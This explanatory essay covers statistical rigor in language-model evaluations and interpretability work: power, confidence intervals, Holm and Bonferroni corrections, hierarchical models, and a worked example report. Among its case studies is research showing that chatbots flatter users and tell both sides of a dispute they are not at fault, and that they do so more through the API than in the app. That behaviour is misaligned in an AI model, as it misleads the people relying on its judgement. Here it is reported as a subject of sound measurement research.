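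No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability papers. *Position* (2026) audits ten of them for the assumptions behind their causal claims, but not for sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that single, unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. The feature scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied show how unstable such estimates can be.

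Developers often leave out even the settings of their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside reports gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports gave none. These figures come from a community database, so a developer's system card (the document that describes a new model and its tests) may contain settings missing from it. But a reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell which responses an interval describes.

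### Low power in 2020 and since

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) combined data from existing papers on language processing and found that underpowered experiments were common. For several tasks in GLUE, a popular set of language tests, most attempts to beat the best system used too few examples to detect the improvement reliably. Typical machine-translation tests, with 2,000 sentences, had about a 75% chance of detecting a real difference of one point in BLEU, a standard translation score.

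By the usual normal approximation, the same 2,000 sentences would have only 26% power to detect a gain of half a point. Low power also leads to exaggerated findings. When such a test did find a significant improvement, the measured gain would average almost a full point, about twice the real one, because only overestimates are large enough to be significant.

Some researchers now calculate sample sizes in advance. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. The 16.0% figure in Bean and colleagues' review suggests such reporting was still uncommon in benchmark papers up to 2024.

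A "yes" on the NeurIPS checklist can refer to very different ways of reporting uncertainty. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) answers yes and reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds (different random starting points) for each experiment. A reader could mistake the mean plus or minus one standard deviation for a 95% interval. With three runs, a 95% interval is about 2.5 times as wide, and the one-standard-deviation range contains the true mean only 77% of the time. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) gives a more helpful answer, which mentions standard errors and significance and explains that figures show either means with confidence intervals or the raw data.

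### Three papers with careful statistics

The papers in the table are good examples rather than a representative sample. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested whether chatbots flatter and side with users more in consumer apps than through an API, the interface for programmers. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gave models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal the path it doesn't choose in a small decision problem.

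| | Klem and Peters | Yang and Wang, main test | Sion, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs of posts | 76 problems per model | 293 pairs from 200 families of problems |
| Responses per prompt | One per API setting, three in the app | One | One reading of the activations, since repeats were identical |
| Interval | Standard errors clustered by prompt | Wilson | Bootstrap that resamples families |
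| Variation covered | Choice of posts, randomness of responses | Choice of problems, randomness of responses | Choice of problem families |
| Correction for many tests | Bonferroni within each group of tests | Holm, on checks for shortcuts in the problems | All four main comparisons must pass; Holm on two others |
| Held-out data | None needed, since the comparisons didn't come from the data | New problems for follow-up tests | Sealed test set, opened once |

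Klem and Peters calculated their sample size in advance and collected 57,000 responses. They also had two people check the model that graded the open-ended answers.

The Holm correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results. On the ten p-values used earlier to compare Bonferroni with Benjamini–Hochberg, Holm would accept two, the same as Bonferroni.

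Yang and Wang also set a standard for their text-matching rule before checking it. A second grader had to agree with at least 85% of the replies in which the rule found a statement that the design was impossible. Under the strict criterion, it agreed on 32 of 38, or 84.2%, which is one reply short. They accordingly describe the support for the rule as partial. (The Wilson interval is 70% to 93%, so 38 replies were too few to show whether the rule met the standard.)

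Sion's main test failed clearly. The classifier got both problems in a pair right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up, a new classifier identified the unchosen path 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.18). A confirmatory test on about 600 new families would have had about 35% power to detect a two-point advantage, so Sion decided not to run it. By the same approximation, 80% power would have required about 1,900 families. The decision not to run the smaller test seems right, because a negative result would have meant very little.

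The follow-up nearly used the wrong chance level too. Sion had planned to count a pair as a success if both answers were right, and to treat 25% as chance. But the two problems in each pair have opposite answers, so a classifier that assigns opposite answers at random will get both right half the time. In simulations of this case, the planned test found an effect every time, although none existed. Sion corrected the test before collecting the data.

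### Error bars that cover the wrong thing

An interval reflects only the factors that varied in the experiment. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies whether a model can pick up another model's traits from training data that seem unrelated to them. For each condition, it trains five copies with different seeds and calculates an interval that accounts for the small number of results. But all five copies learn from the same dataset, so if that dataset transmitted the trait unusually well, all five results would be too high and the interval wouldn't show it.

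The paper discloses this and also states that it does not correct for multiple comparisons. It explains that it claims only that traits are transmitted broadly, and that each case serves as a replication. That is fair as long as nobody picks out one case and treats its interval as a test.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) handles a similar problem well. It plants several errors in each research paper and measures how many an AI reviewer finds. A reviewer that finds one error in a paper is more likely to find the others, so the study calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers 5,000 times.

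Some headline results are reported without an interval. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes an agent that interprets activations by looking up similar ones in a database. The paper reports gains over other tools, such as 0.10 in AUROC on "hard negatives", texts that are close to a concept but avoid it. The test set has only two to eight of these per concept. With five hard negatives and 36 positive examples, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.17. Averaging over ten concepts would reduce this to about 0.05, so the gain may well be real, but the paper should have included an interval.

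### What official guidance asks for

NIST opened a draft on automated benchmark evaluations for comment in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST asks evaluators in the draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

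The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces guidance for outside evaluators that an international network of government institutes released in July. In a related post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED Canada asks evaluators to share enough information for others to understand a result and use it responsibly.

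McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) give more specific advice in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. They recommend calculating how many cases are needed to detect a difference that matters, repeating runs, and correcting for multiple tests when using the same data to answer several questions. They also suggest lowering the temperature to reduce randomness, whereas Miller advises against setting it to zero.

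### Simple standard errors or hierarchical models

Statisticians who work on AI evaluation disagree about how much modeling an error bar needs. Miller takes the average, calculates a standard error, and clusters it if the results are related. Anyone can check this with a spreadsheet, and the method requires few assumptions about the data.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical Bayesian models instead. It argues that evaluations now have a nested structure, such as several attempts at each task and several tasks in each area, and that testing the most advanced systems is expensive. A hierarchical model estimates every level at once and uses data from the other groups to inform each group's estimate.

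Suppose again that half of all prompts produce a behavior 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If a prompt produces it in both of two responses, the raw rate is 100%. A simple hierarchical model, given how much prompts vary, would pull this toward the overall average of 50% and estimate 76%, which is exactly right here. But if a prompt produces the behavior in ten responses out of ten, the same model estimates 92%, although no prompt has a rate above 80%. This estimate is too high because the model uses a smooth distribution of rates around the average, while the actual rates form two groups.

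Keller and colleagues used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to compare simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, shows that both methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, though the method offers some ways to check them.

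Mixed models can also show where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Accuracy varied more between questions on the task about tables, while the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again on the task about logical fallacies. A tester would therefore learn more from adding new questions to the table task than to the fallacy task.

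The simple method is enough for a single claim tested with one response to each of several hundred random prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary clustered intervals are too narrow when groups are few or unequal, so a hierarchical model is more useful in those cases. Reporting the simple result as well takes one more line, and a large difference between the two results is a reason to check the hierarchical model's assumptions.

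### What the error bar leaves out

Even a well-calculated interval usually covers only the randomness of the responses and, at best, the choice of prompts from one source. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organizations reported the same metric for a model, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Many of these gaps probably come from differences in setup, which an interval from one organization wouldn't cover.

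Testing a model through a different interface can change the result by more than sampling error would. Klem and Peters presented 1,000 disputes from both sides and counted how often a model told both people that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of disputes through the API, with an ordinary confidence interval of about 80% to 85%, but in only 43% through the consumer app. The interval is valid for the API, but using the API result to describe the app would overstate the rate by about 39 points.

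The wording of the request also matters. In Yang and Wang's study, Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beam designs when asked for a full set of calculations (interval 1% to 24%). When asked only whether a design was feasible, it rejected all 20 impossible beams in a new set (interval 84% to 100%), though the new problems also stated their assumptions more clearly. This is a problem of elicitation, meaning how well a test brings out what a model can do. More responses to the original request would only have narrowed the first interval.

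Grader errors need their own estimate, as the threat example showed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* lists the institute's separate published methods for graders and for elicitation alongside HiBayES. A tester can include some of these sources of error in the interval by randomly varying the wording or grader, and should name the ones that stayed fixed.

### A model report

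The following report is about an invented explanation. An agent noticed that a model seemed to leave out safety warnings when users were in a hurry. The tester set the threshold and the sample size before collecting the responses.

| Item | What the tester reports |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "The model leaves out safety warnings when the user is in a hurry." |
| Claim | On home-repair questions, saying that the user is in a hurry lowers the share of responses with a safety warning by at least 10 points, compared with a neutral sentence |
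| Origin | An agent wrote 12 explanations from 200 other prompts, and 3 went on to testing |
| Inputs | 300 prompts, drawn at random from 4,200 home-repair questions in one month's log, without near-duplicates |
| Responses | One to each version of each prompt through the API, at the default temperature (600 in all) |
| Planned power | 90%, if the real drop is 25 points, 40% of pairs change and the grader makes errors on 4% of responses |
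| Raw result | Warnings in 216 neutral versions and 132 hurried ones; 102 pairs lost the warning and 18 gained it |
| Raw drop | 28 points (95% interval 21 to 34) |
| Wording | Three hurried sentences, each used on 100 prompts, with drops of 31, 29 and 24 points |
| Grader | Another model, which saw only the response |
| Human check | 100 random responses from each version, with 4 disagreements in each; the person found 72 warnings to the grader's 70 in the neutral versions, and both found 45 in the hurried ones |
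| Corrected drop | 30 points (95% interval 22 to 38), or 20 to 40 after a Bonferroni correction for three tests |
| Help with prediction | Accuracy of 63% without the explanation and 71% with it, with 45 predictions corrected and 21 spoiled; a gain of 8 points (3 to 13) |
| Simple baseline | 60%, from predicting that the hurried version will match the neutral one |
| Rival explanation | On 150 other prompts, "Please keep it short" lowered the rate by 26 points (16 to 35) |
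| Not tested | Other topics, other languages, the consumer app, later versions of the model |

The correction adds 2 points to the rate for neutral versions, because the grader found 2 fewer warnings than the person did in 100 responses. It doesn't change the other rate, so the drop grows from 28 points to 30. The raw drop has a standard error of 3.3 points. Because a person checked only a third of the responses, the grader's errors contribute another 2.3 points, for a combined standard error of √(3.3² + 2.3²), or 4.0 points. The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 4.0. With three tests, a Bonferroni adjustment replaces 1.96 with 2.39.

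Even the wider interval is entirely above the 10-point threshold, so the claim passes. Each of the three wordings has a margin of error of about 11 points, which means the differences between their results could easily be due to chance.

The explanation is less certain than the claim. Asking for a short answer lowered the rate of warnings almost as much as being in a hurry did, so the model may be writing shorter answers for hurried users and dropping the warnings to save space. A tester could check this by adding "I'm in a hurry, but please give me a full answer" and seeing whether the warnings return.
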